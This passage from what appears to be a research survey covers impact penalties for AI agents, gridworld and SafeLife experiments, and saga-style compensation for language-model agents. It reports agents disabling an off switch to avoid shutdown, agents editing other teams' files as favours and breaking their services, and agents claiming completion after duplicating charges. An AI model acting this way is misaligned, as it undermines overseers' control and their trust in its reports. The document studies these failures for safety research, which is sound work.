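Lindner and colleagues propose that the rollout follow the agent's current policy. The agent could then open the door without being penalized for the vase, as long as its policy is to close the door afterward.

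Naiff and Goel examine a version in which the agent chooses a whole policy for the next $\tau$ steps. This amounts to restarting the inaction baseline every $\tau$ steps, so it permits offsetting within those steps and misses harm that arrives later. They find short-term offsetting tolerable and often useful. Undoing something long afterwards is more dangerous, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it.

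The agent may also change its plan partway through. Suppose breaking the vase counts as a loss of 1, and the time spent closing the door counts as a loss of 0.1. At the start, the plan to open the door and close it again has a loss of 0.1, and the plan to leave it open has a loss of 1. Once the agent is outside, leaving the door open matches the stepwise baseline and adds no loss, while closing it still adds 0.1. An agent that reconsiders at every step will therefore abandon the plan that earned it the low penalty and leave the door open. The designer would have to commit the agent to its original plan, or penalize it again for abandoning that plan.

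The method would also permit very risky actions if the agent plans to repair the damage. An agent could delete a production database with little penalty if its policy is to restore the backup and its model predicts that the backup works. Chen is stricter about the choice of policy. The same fixed continuation policy follows both the action and the alternative, and an action that lowers risk gets no credit. Chen also states that the penalty isn't unique, since it depends on which policy the designer fixes.

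### When doing nothing is unsafe

In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the baseline always contains a crash. The agent therefore receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

Suppose an agent clears a queue of customer orders every minute, and the queue overflows if it stops. The orders are lost in the inaction baseline, so if the agent sets off a cascade that deletes them, relative reachability counts no loss. AUP would even penalize the agent for clearing the queue, because this improves on doing nothing.

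Krakovna and colleagues argued in 2020 that the baseline should represent what happens by default, even if that isn't safe, because its purpose is to filter out events that the agent didn't cause. This is reasonable for a new agent, but less so for one that others depend on. If people used to clear a queue and stopped when the agent took over, the agent suddenly doing nothing is hardly the default.

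*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) uses a different baseline, a world in which the signal that turns the AI on never gets through. This is a better comparison for the queue, because people in that world would presumably still be doing the work. It is harder to simulate, though, and Armstrong and Levinstein mention that people would probably try to switch the AI on again.

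Many researchers still use the simpler stepwise inaction baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it because it avoids penalizing one action several times. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes an alternative from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, which compares the agent with one that always hands the decision to a human. Kosoy proposed this comparison to measure performance, but it would also suit a service that a person can take over.

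Chen's version, the most concrete, gives each kind of action its own safe default, which commits the agent to as little as possible while keeping the same intent. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and for deleting a database table it is logging the proposed change. The contract fixes these defaults beforehand so that an operator can't pick the one that makes the charge smallest. Some defaults will still do harm. For example, a payment that waits for approval may arrive late, and the customer may lose a delivery. Someone also has to write a default for every kind of action, which is feasible for a limited set of tools.

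### When every action has remote effects

For Armstrong and Levinstein, the fundamental challenge is that everything an AI does or doesn't do changes the future. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast on the day of a very close election. A capricious voter gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and Alice wins. They argue that this shouldn't count as high impact, because many trivial things could have swung such an election.

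Lindner and colleagues point out that if even ordinary actions such as moving lead to a future quite unlike the baseline, every action incurs a large penalty and the agent does nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight until the agent acts, the penalty may no longer prevent serious damage. This problem gets worse as the agent gets better at prediction, because it can trace more of its remote effects.

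Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to compare probabilities over a coarse description of the world. They would choose millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If $X$ is the event that the AI is on, and $V_w$ is the list of values in world $w$, one possible penalty is

$$R = \max_w \big|\,P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\,\big|$$

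An AI that can't foresee the effect of apricots assigns about the same probability to Alice's outcome whether or not it serves them, so the penalty for serving them is close to zero. A known removal job raises the probability that User X loses C from near 0 to near 1, so its penalty is large. Comparing probabilities therefore separates a predictable cascade from chaotic noise, which answers the objection.

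However, this particular formula can make $R$ tiny even when the AI is certain to change one of the quantities. If a hundred others in the list behave like independent coin tosses, no complete list of values has a probability above $2^{-100}$, so $R$ can't exceed $2^{-100}$. Adding up the differences over all lists of values, instead of taking the largest, would fix this.

Lindner and colleagues raise two other problems with coarse variables. Small disturbances can still grow until they affect coarse quantities such as the weather. An advanced AI may also need to change how it represents the world, and the designer would then lose control over the level of detail. Naiff and Goel add Armstrong's objection about the choice of quantities. If an AI's actions slightly shift the Earth's motion and this displaces planets in a billion years, a measure based on large physical objects will rate that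 as a far larger impact than the death of all humans.

Lindner and colleagues nevertheless see promise in comparing probabilities and averaging over disturbances that the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper gives a counterexample in which a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase in 10% of cases. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase in the others. But it could match the baseline probabilities exactly by stopping the person every time and then breaking the vase itself in 10% of cases. To detect this, the measure has to compare individual cases with the same random events in both futures, and Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to do that outside a simulation.

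Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a very high penalty weight and lowering it gradually. They warn that the agent could stay inactive through a million reductions and become dangerous at the next, and that there may be no safe range of weights. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* offers a partial solution, which raises the weight after each observed bad outcome and lowers it otherwise, so that the long-run rate of these outcomes stays at or below a chosen target. But if a cascade causes damage that nobody notices, this method lowers the weight as if nothing bad had happened.

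### Whose effect it is

A comparison of futures penalizes the agent for everything that would have gone differently without its action, including what other people and programs did in response. With several actors, the penalties may not add up to the damage. Suppose the clearance rule runs once a night and lowers the clearance of any user with more than three assets. If User X has two assets and two agents each assign one more, removing either assignment would have kept User X's clearance from being lowered, so each agent is penalized for the whole loss. If User X starts with three assets, either assignment alone is enough to trigger the rule, so removing one changes nothing and neither agent is penalized.

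The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. It gives each agent half of the loss in both cases. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) define the part of an action's effect that passes through the responses of other agents. Their 2024 paper, *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, uses the Shapley value to divide that part among those agents.

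In the 2024 paper's main example, a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient for sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. About 46% of this effect passes through what the clinician and the AI would have done differently afterwards, and the other 54% through the patient's condition.

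The method explains a run that has already happened, but a penalty has to work before the agent acts. The method also needs a causal model and assumptions about hidden factors, because different models can fit the same observations and still give different results for what would have happened otherwise.

To handle combined actions, Chen bases the charge on the total exposure within a boundary, such as one company over a certain period, and charges each action for the increase it causes. The charges therefore add up to the same total however finely the actions are split. If exposure is the number of assets that User X holds, the fourth assignment is charged for crossing the threshold. The total is guaranteed only within the boundary, so an operator could still lower the charge by spreading the actions over several companies or proxy agents unless the contract links them.

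Armstrong and Levinstein also worry that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to the existence and output of the others, but call this a patch. Elsewhere in the paper, indifference makes a large joint effect possible. In their example, one AI supplies the x-coordinate for a laser and another supplies the y-coordinate, each acting as if the other were off, and together they deflect an asteroid.

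If an impact penalty excludes all effects that pass through people, an agent can do damage by persuading somebody to do it, a loophole that Naiff and Goel point out. But including all these effects gives the agent a reason to steer people's decisions. Business rules are easier to handle because they make no decisions of their own, so a designer can count their whole reaction as the agent's effect.

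## Experiments with impact penalties in simulated worlds

Researchers have tested impact penalties mostly in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time. The program that runs such a world can simulate inaction exactly, so test conditions are close to ideal. But very few of the experiments include a delayed effect for the penalty to detect.

### Sushi, Vase and Box

Krakovna and colleagues compared penalties in three gridworlds. In Sushi, the conveyor-belt example with the customer's dish, the agent can reach its goal in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. In Vase, the conveyor-belt example with the rescued vase, the agent could put the vase back on the belt at any time in the rest of the 20-step episode. In Box, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can take the shortest route by pushing the box into a corner, where it gets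 stuck permanently, or a slightly longer route by pushing it to the side, where the agent can still move it.

The agent used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated values for every action in every state and updates it after each step. It trained for 10,000 episodes. Its share of random actions fell steadily to zero over the first 9,000 and stayed there. The researchers averaged the results over 20 runs that differed only in their random seed. They used a perfect model to predict the outcomes of doing nothing, but the agent had to learn from experience which states it could reach.

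A hidden score measured how well the agent did what the designers intended, from 0 for the unsafe behavior to 1 for the best. The agent never received this score, but the researchers used it to choose the penalty weight $\beta$. For each penalty in each world, they tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the highest score. The results therefore show each penalty at the best of these weights. The designer of a real system would have to choose a weight without such a score.

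| Penalty | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | mostly safe (0.8) | safe (0.98) | unsafe (0) |
| Unreachability of the baseline, stepwise baseline | safe | safe | unsafe |
| Relative reachability, starting state baseline | unsafe | safe | safe |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, discounted | safe | unsafe | safe |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, undiscounted | safe | safe | safe |
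| Relative reachability, stepwise baseline with rollouts | safe | safe | safe |

The relative reachability rows use the version that counts only losses. AUP's measure also passed all three worlds with the stepwise baseline but failed Sushi with the starting state baseline. With the inaction baseline, its usual version put the vase back on the belt. A variant that counted only losses sometimes did too, which Krakovna and colleagues attributed to learning that hadn't converged.

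The top row, for an agent without any penalty, matters most for cascades. That agent already behaves well in Vase and mostly well in Sushi, so these two worlds test whether a penalty creates new problems. Only Box tests whether a penalty prevents damage, and that damage happens as soon as the agent pushes the box. Inaction rollouts passed all three worlds, but none of the worlds required them to detect a delayed effect.

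Krakovna and colleagues also ran a fourth world, in which an off switch acts after a delay. They reported no results for the stepwise baseline there because their rollout code assumed a deterministic environment, and this world is not deterministic.

### A shutdown two steps away

Turner and colleagues introduced the off-switch world in the first AUP experiments and called it Correction. It is a gridworld version of their shutdown example, and the agent cannot reach its goal in the two steps before shutdown. The best outcome is therefore for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail the task. Four other worlds tested whether the agent would wedge a box into a corner, bump into a pacing person, put a vase back on a conveyor belt after rescuing it, or stop a pallet on its way to someone.

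One AUP agent learned from experience and compared each action with doing nothing for a single step. It had 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals, though five were enough in the box world. It failed Correction because the one-step comparison underestimates the effect of the delayed shutdown, but it passed the other four worlds.

Raising the penalty weight $\lambda$ didn't solve the problem. The agent left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and every auxiliary goal with it, so the agent's net reward for finishing a task is $1-\lambda$. When $\lambda$ is above 1, this reward is negative, and the agent never completes any task that ends at a goal. It probably left the switch alone only because it no longer had a reason to keep running.

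The other AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model and used rollouts up to step 9. It passed all five worlds. The same planner failed Correction when it penalized only losses. Relative reachability also failed Correction when it used the inaction baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on gains, but they didn't test this.

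Like Turner and colleagues, Krakovna and colleagues found that penalizing gains is what protects the switch under the inaction baseline. Under the starting state baseline, however, Turner and colleagues' agent disabled the switch, while all of Krakovna and colleagues' agents left it alone. So even in a world this small, the result depends on details of the implementation.

Correction is the clearest evidence that rollouts can detect a delayed effect, but its causal chain has only one link and takes two steps. The planner had an exact model of the shutdown rule, and its rollouts extended well past the moment when the rule applied. Turner and colleagues found that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollout covered the relevant interaction. In a company's software, much of the difficulty would be knowing how long a rollout needs to be to do that.

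### Disturbances that spread by themselves

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced worlds in which effects can travel. SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbors. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes to life, a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and every other cell stays the same.

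Under these rules, changing one cell can have very different results. The table gives three examples on an otherwise empty board, all of which follow from the rules.

| Change to one cell | Live cells just afterwards | Live cells in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a corner of a two-by-two square | 3 | 4 (the square grows back) |
| Remove an end of a row of three | 2 | 0 |
| Add a cell beside the middle of a row of three | 4 | 12 (four rows of three, nine steps later) |

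Each action immediately changes one cell. In SafeLife, the agent also freezes the eight cells around it, so the consequences often begin only when it moves away.

The agent must build patterns in marked squares or remove red cells, then leave through an exit. Green patterns stand in the way. They don't affect the reward, and many of them are fragile. Some levels also contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

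To score side effects, Wainwright and Eckersley run a copy of the level without the agent for as long as the episode lasted. Then they let both versions run for another 1,000 steps and average how often each kind of cell occupies each square. The score is the earth mover's distance between the two averages, which is the least total work needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell by one square adds about 0.2 to the score, moving it by five adds 0.76, and creating or deleting a cell adds 1.

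This is a good way to score a cascade, because most disturbances end within the extra 1,000 steps. But it requires an exact copy of the world, and it has a noise floor where spawners are active. Two random runs differ by about 10% of the number of random cells even if the agent touches nothing, so a small cascade among those cells could go unnoticed. Wainwright and Eckersley use the score only for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells rather than to avoid side effects in general.

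The researchers trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and tested them on 100 fixed levels of each type. The agents became competent at their tasks but caused large side effects. The researchers also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In levels without spawners, the penalty reduced the damage somewhat, but agents performed worse at their tasks. In levels with spawners, the penalty grew whatever the agent did, and agents learned to destroy the yellow patterns to restore the original board.

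The navigation levels come closest to the problem of cascades. The agent only has to reach the exit, but green oscillating patterns and yellow random ones lie in its path. Walking through either has a similar effect at first, but the yellow pattern soon grows back and the green one doesn't, so a safe agent has to anticipate what happens after it has passed. The agents struggled with these levels even without a penalty, and mild penalties made them no safer while nearly stopping them from finding the exit. This shows a failure of the starting state penalty only, as Wainwright and Eckersley did not test relative reachability or AUP.

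### AUP in SafeLife

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made AUP work in SafeLife, where a level has billions of possible states, too many to list in a table. The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. The single auxiliary goal was to make that number large. A second network spent a million steps learning how well the agent could do at this goal after each action, and the main training then penalized changes in that value.

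| Task | Side effects compared with plain PPO | Task reward compared with plain PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns, with spawners | 39% | 111% |

AUP's result on the task with spawners is the most impressive, because the starting state penalty usually left the agent with no reward there. In the task of removing red cells, AUP prevented only a quarter of the damage, and the starting state penalty did much better. The starting state penalty also did better on side effects in the third task. The worlds in these last two tasks stay still unless the agent disturbs them, so the agent probably caused any difference from the start.

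This version of AUP needs no simulator or list of rules. The learned values reflect whatever usually follows an action, including the spread of a disturbance, so the penalty can register some delayed effects even though it compares only one step. It gives little weight to effects far in the future, however, because the networks used a discount of 0.97, at which a reward 100 steps away counts for about 5% of an immediate one. The penalty also misses any spread that doesn't affect the auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues mention spatially distant effects that don't show up in the auxiliary values as an open problem.

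Some settings had effects that were hard to explain. Using more than two auxiliary goals made the results worse, although more goals had helped in the small gridworlds. A penalty weight a few times too high made the agent stop moving. The penalty also shapes only what the agent eventually learns, so the agent can still do serious damage during training, which would rule out training it this way on a live database.

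The main comparison scored each agent on the eight levels it had trained on. A further test used a new level for every episode. Side effects tended to rise with the number of levels, but even AUP's worst setting caused fewer than plain PPO. This suggests that the method can handle new layouts. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) also used SafeLife, because earlier work had mostly stayed in worlds small enough to represent in a table.

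None of these experiments changed the rules between training and testing. A new SafeLife level has different patterns, but a cell with three live neighbors still comes to life. At User X's company, a test with changed rules would mean training an agent before someone adds the removal rule and testing it afterwards. The agent's learned values would then be wrong at the point where the new cascade begins. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already named transfer to totally new applications as the eventual goal for side-effect penalties.

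### Recent work with larger agents

Little work has followed since 2025, and most of it borrows only one part of an impact measure. *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) trains agents in skills that each change a few chosen variables, and penalizes them for how far all the other variables have moved from their starting values. The penalty counts any downstream change to those other variables, no matter who or what made it. It also counts changes that would have happened anyway, which is why the starting state penalty failed in SafeLife. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* uses a penalty like AUP's that counts only negative changes, the choice that made AUP fail Correction.

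*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents at evaluation time rather than in training. The method most similar to AUP, from *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, works while the agent is already running. Several weaker models score each possible action and a cautious default, and the penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and the default's.

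In a test on 300 real programming problems, a coding agent wrote three patches for each problem, and about half of the most thorough patches contained a deliberately planted vulnerability. Without the penalty, the system chose a vulnerable patch in 55% of cases and solved 29% of the problems. With a target of 5%, it chose a vulnerable patch in 5% of cases and solved 14.3%. Always taking the default, the least thorough patch, which was never vulnerable, would have solved 12%, so most of the safety came from falling back on it. In a text adventure game with a target of 10%, the rate of ethical violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the reward fell only from 54 to 49.

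These scores replace AUP's calculation of what the agent could still achieve. The penalty includes a cascade started by an action only if the weaker models predict it. The programming test didn't check whether they can, because the vulnerability was in the patch itself.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, used a fixed set of rules during training to check each action and penalize forbidden ones, such as deleting a whole directory. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small language model trained this way committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for a model trained only on outcomes. Both rarely completed the tasks (about 10% and 12%). When Li and Shi used a penalty without an outcome reward, task success fell to zero in every run, much as the SafeLife agents stopped moving when the penalty weight was too high. The checks use only the action and the state just before it, so a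 permitted write that starts a harmful cascade gets no penalty.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studies something closer to a downstream effect. Its agents share a code repository, and each may edit only its own files. An agent that changes a file as a favor to another can break a service that belongs to an absent team. This happened in 43.7% of completed favors on tasks designed as traps, although a safe alternative always existed. The paper also examines whether penalties or feedback about downstream harm can make such favors safer. It defines harm by comparing the team's reward just before and just after the edit, so it leaves out any harm an automatic rule causes later.

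## Sagas and the limits of undoing distributed work

If a penalty fails to prevent a harmful change, somebody has to undo it. This is easy inside one database, which can cancel a whole transaction, including whatever its triggers did. The two-phase commit protocol can do the same for work spread over several systems, but it slows them down. Software engineers therefore often use a saga, a long transaction split into steps, each paired with an action that compensates for it. Several recent safety tools for language-model agents use this design.

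### The saga's guarantee

*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) introduced the idea to solve a performance problem. A database normally locks the records a transaction uses until the transaction ends, so that others can't see or change half-finished work. This works well when a transaction takes milliseconds, but one that takes hours delays every other transaction that needs those records. It also makes deadlocks more likely, where transactions wait forever for each other's locks. According to an analysis the paper cites, deadlock frequency grows with the fourth power of a transaction's size, so using twice as many records makes deadlocks sixteen times as frequent.

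Their solution is to split the long transaction into smaller ones, $T_1$ to $T_n$. Each step commits as soon as it is done, which makes its changes permanent and releases its locks. For each step $T_i$ the programmer also writes a compensating transaction $C_i$ (the last step needs none if the saga ends with it). The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \dots, T_j,\; C_j, \dots, C_1 \quad (0 \le j < n)$$

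Either all the steps finish, or the system compensates for the finished ones in reverse order.

A compensating transaction makes up for a step but doesn't necessarily restore the state that preceded it. If $T_i$ reserves a seat on a flight, then $C_i$ has to subtract one from the current number of reservations. It can't write back the old number, because other passengers may have booked or cancelled in the meantime.

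Running the compensations is called backward recovery. In forward recovery, the system instead saves its place between steps and continues from there after a crash. The two can be mixed. If the system last saved its place after $T_1$ and crashes after $T_2$, it can run $C_2$, repeat $T_2$ and continue. If it saves its place before every step and nobody may abort the saga, it needs no compensations. It retries each step until the step succeeds, which assumes that every step eventually will. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest this for jobs such as paying interest on every account in a bank.

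A compensation can also fail, for example because of a bug, leaving the saga unable to finish or cancel. Garcia-Molina and Salem propose either using a backup version of the code or having a programmer repair it by hand, which they admit is inelegant. The stalled saga holds no locks during the repair, so other transactions can continue, but they can also read the half-finished state.

### Coordinators, events and repeated messages

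A saga can run across several services through orchestration or choreography. In orchestration, a central program calls each service in turn, records which steps have finished, and calls the compensations if one fails. In choreography, each service reacts to an event from the previous one and publishes its own, without a central program, like the departments in Hohpe's example of an order. According to AWS's *Saga patterns*, if a step fails, the saga publishes an event that leads to a retry or compensation.

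A choreographed saga is a deliberately designed cascade, with a second cascade to compensate for it. It is easy to extend, but no single program contains a list of all the steps. An orchestrator does contain such a list, but it covers only the saga's own steps, and other services can still subscribe to the events that those steps publish.

Both versions depend on messages, and the same message may arrive twice. Suppose a payment service charges a card but its confirmation gets lost. The sender receives nothing, just as if the request had been lost, so it sends the request again. This is safe only if the step is idempotent, meaning that running it twice has the same effect as running it once. "Subtract three from the stock" is not idempotent, but "Reserve three for order 812" is if the warehouse first checks for an existing reservation for that order. Many services let the sender attach an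 idempotency key, a unique label for the request, and carry out only the first request with that label. Third Bit's *The Saga Pattern* requires compensations to be idempotent as well, since the system may have to retry them.

Messages can also arrive late. arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a reference page for software architects, warns about a step that times out and then succeeds after its compensation has already run, such as a charge that lands after its refund. It recommends testing by delivering a compensation before its step, and by replaying every message to check that each side effect happens exactly once.

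### An order that fails at shipping

Suppose a customer orders three coffee machines for $300 from a shop that has five. The saga has four steps: charge the card, reserve the machines, email a confirmation, and book a courier. The shop also has a purchasing system, outside the saga, that orders twenty more machines from the supplier when fewer than three are available and none are on order. The last step of the saga fails because the courier doesn't deliver to the customer's address.

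| Event | Machines available | Machines on order |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 0 |
| $T_1$ charges the card | 5 | 0 |
| $T_2$ reserves three machines | 2 | 0 |
| The purchasing system reacts | 2 | 20 |
| $T_3$ sends the confirmation email | 2 | 20 |
| Another customer reserves one machine | 1 | 20 |
| $T_4$ fails | 1 | 20 |
| $C_3$ sends an apology | 1 | 20 |
| $C_2$ releases the three machines | 4 | 20 |
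| $C_1$ refunds the $300 | 4 | 20 |

The compensation for the reservation fully undoes it by adding three to the current number. The shop ends up with four machines available, as many as if the first customer had never ordered. If the compensation had reset the number to the original five, the shop could have sold the other customer's machine twice.

The refund and the apology only make up for what happened. The customer was without $300 for a while, and another payment may have failed as a result. The customer has also read the confirmation and may have given away an old coffee machine.

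The saga doesn't undo the purchase of the twenty machines. If the first customer hadn't ordered, the number available would have fallen only to four, and the purchasing system would have bought nothing. But an orchestrator will still record a complete rollback, because every finished step has been compensated.

Reordering the steps would help with the email. arc42 advises against sending an email before the pivot, the step after which the saga can only go forward. If the shop emails the customer after booking the courier, it won't have to apologize for a false confirmation. Reordering doesn't help with the twenty machines, because the purchasing system reacts to the reservation, which the shop has to make before it can ship them.

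### Missing isolation

A saga gives up isolation, which prevents transactions from seeing each other's unfinished changes. Other transactions might see the effects of a partly finished saga, and when a compensation runs, Garcia-Molina and Salem's system makes "no effort" to notify or abort those transactions.

A downstream effect usually begins when another system reads a change and acts on it. Compensation reverses the saga's own steps but leaves the other system's actions in place, and for cascades this is the most important fact about sagas. The purchasing system read a stock level of two, which was correct at the time but resulted from an order that would never go through.

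Two-phase commit, the usual protocol for restoring isolation, locks records in every service until all of them are ready to commit. The Main Thread's *The Saga Pattern* argues that this treats a network of services as one big database and reduces availability and performance. Here, the locks would stop anyone else from buying a coffee machine until the courier had answered.

Some partial remedies take less work. The warehouse could mark the reservation as provisional until the courier accepts the parcel, and the purchasing system could ignore provisional reservations, although it would then react late to real shortages. Or the purchasing system could cancel its own order when the stock is released, if the supplier hasn't shipped yet. Either way, a programmer has to know that the purchasing system reads the stock level.

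User X's company has the same problem. The obvious compensation for assigning asset D is to remove it, which succeeds but changes nothing because the removal rule has already removed D by then. User X still lacks asset C and a clearance level, and the agent can't simply give C back because it requires clearance 4 and User X now has 3. Compensations are also ordinary writes, so they can set off business rules of their own. Some failures also continue after someone has removed their trigger.

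### Three meanings of "reversible"

"Reversible" can mean that the earlier state is still reachable, which relative reachability measures. It can also mean that somebody has prepared a compensating action, as a saga requires, or that no outside party has acted on the change yet, so undoing it leaves nothing behind. A change often meets some of these conditions but not others.

| Change | Earlier state reachable? | Compensation prepared? | Nobody else has acted on it? |
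|---|---|---|---|
| Reserving the coffee machines, after the purchasing system has reacted | yes, in the warehouse's records | yes | no |
| Overwriting a setting whose old value is in someone's notes | yes | no | yes |
| Deleting the only copy of a draft that nobody has read | no | no | yes |
| Sending an email that the customer hasn't opened | no | only an apology | yes, so far |

Reachability again depends on what the state description includes. If it includes the supplier's order book, the shop can return to the earlier state only if the supplier accepts a cancellation.

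The longer a change lasts, the more likely it is that someone has acted on it. A reservation that lasts one second will probably affect nobody, but one that lasts a week may lead to purchases, staffing decisions and lost sales. This is a reason to compensate quickly, but a stepwise inaction baseline gives an agent no incentive to do so, as in the open door example.

### Sagas for language-model agents

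*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of language-model agents. In its main example, a model drafts a trip to Berlin and Cologne, the user approves it, and the system turns the plan into a saga in which each booking has a matching cancellation. The system stores the bookings, a log of operations and a graph of their dependencies outside the model's context so that they aren't lost. When a step fails, the system uses the graph to determine which other bookings to cancel. Separate validation agents check each result because language models are unreliable at finding their own mistakes.

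Chang and Geng's evidence consists of case studies on four planning problems. In one, Pat has just picked up two wedding guests at the airport when an accident triples travel times there. DeepSeek R1, one of the models they tested without SagaLLM, produced a new plan in which Pat set out for the airport again. SagaLLM's permanent log of finished actions is meant to prevent this mistake. The case studies are scheduling puzzles without reported success rates, and they provide more evidence about memory than about compensation. Chang and Geng also describe compensation as a return to the original state, which is a stronger claim than Garcia-Molina and Salem made.

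*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles most of the recovery instead of leaving it to the model. The software intercepts and logs every tool call, meaning every action the agent takes through another program. If a call fails, the software retries it when the error looks temporary, then asks a language model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, it runs a compensation for each finished call in reverse order, then adds a report to the agent's context.

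To do this, the software needs pairs of tools such as "book flight" and "cancel flight". The developer can list them in the agent's code, or the maker of a tool can include them in the tool's description. If neither does, the software uses a language model to find them.

| Test | Plain agent | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service, success rate | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail customer service, success rate | 90% | 98% | 100% |
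| Telecom customer service, success rate | 45% | 100% | 99% |
| Three flight bookings, the third always fails | 0 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The first three rows come from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, where handing the customer to a human without leaving side effects also counts as success. The last row is the best test of a saga, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that worked, but it is also the weakest evidence, with only three runs. When Perera and colleagues repeated it with GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every method failed all three runs. They also had to repair SagaLLM's published code before they could run it.

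Undoing too much is also a risk. Perera and colleagues counted 137 compensations by SagaLLM on a dinner-planning problem and attributed them to needless replanning. In a live system, each compensation would be another change for other programs to react to.

RAC's most serious gap is that it treats a tool as having no side effects when the software can't find a compensation for that tool. Perera and colleagues state this assumption openly. They chose it because raising an error instead would block harmless operations that can't be undone, such as printing a message. But the assumption also covers sending an email, and tools without a compensation are often the ones whose effects are hardest to undo.

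### Actions that happen twice

RAC starts to recover when it detects an error, but an error doesn't always mean that the action failed. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studies how agents behave when they can't tell whether an action failed. Its test environment, LIMBO, simulates six services for tasks such as billing customers and announcing a software release. LIMBO injects faults and keeps a ledger of every effect that occurred. Li ran 25,930 episodes with nine models. The table shows how often the six strongest models duplicated an action.

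| Fault | What the agent sees | What really happened | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost confirmation | a timeout | the action took effect at once | 0.5% |
| Late commit | a timeout | the action took effect 90 seconds after the request | 56% |
| Redelivery | success | the network delivered the request twice | 74% |

These models usually check whether an action took effect before they repeat it. This prevents duplicates when the action took effect but the confirmation was lost. But if the commit is late, the check finds nothing because the first request is still on its way, so the model sends another and both take effect.

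Li proves that checking alone can't solve this. Suppose a request times out, and either it is lost for good or it will take effect after a delay $\delta$. Suppose also that the agent always completes its task within time $T$ when the request is lost, which means it must resend the request by then. New changes take up to $\lambda$ to show up when the agent reads the records. If $\delta$ is longer than $T + \lambda$, the agent has seen the same things in both cases by the time it resends, so it also resends when the request is only delayed. The original request then takes effect too, and the action happens twice.

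An agent that knows an upper limit on the delay can wait that long before checking. When the delay was 90 seconds, waiting two minutes led to exactly-once success in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour led to success in only 84%, and episodes averaged about 50 minutes.

Idempotency keys work better because they make repeating a request harmless. In a comparison across four models, offering keys on every action that needed one cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of the first request or changed it for the retry.

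Checks that miss late effects may do harm. When an action couldn't be checked, agents asked a human operator in 87% of episodes with such a fault, and they duplicated only 13% of these actions. When they could check, they relied on the check and duplicated about 30% of the actions that weren't safe to repeat. Li also tested a safety layer that told the model it would verify each retry. With this layer, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often, and its duplication rate after late commits rose from 50% to 71%.

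LIMBO counts a duplicate even if the agent later reverses it because, in Li's words, "a refunded double charge was still charged." Most agents never reversed their duplicates. In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, which gives nobody a reason to start a compensation. However, the duplicates are all repeated direct actions, and the study doesn't test whether agents notice what other systems do in response.

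### Looking for an inverse before acting

The other tools try to repair an action afterwards, while *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) checks beforehand whether it can be reversed. A person assigns each tool that changes something to one of five reversibility tiers.

| Tier | Meaning | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | another tool undoes it exactly | two tools that set and clear the same field | $w$ |
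| 2 | the tool can undo itself while a condition holds | changing the bags on a reservation | $w$, or 0 if the condition fails |
| 3 | another action makes up for it at a cost | changing a flight and paying the difference | $w(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| 4 | it uses something up | redeeming a single-use certificate | 0 |
| 5 | it has an external effect | sending an email | 0 |

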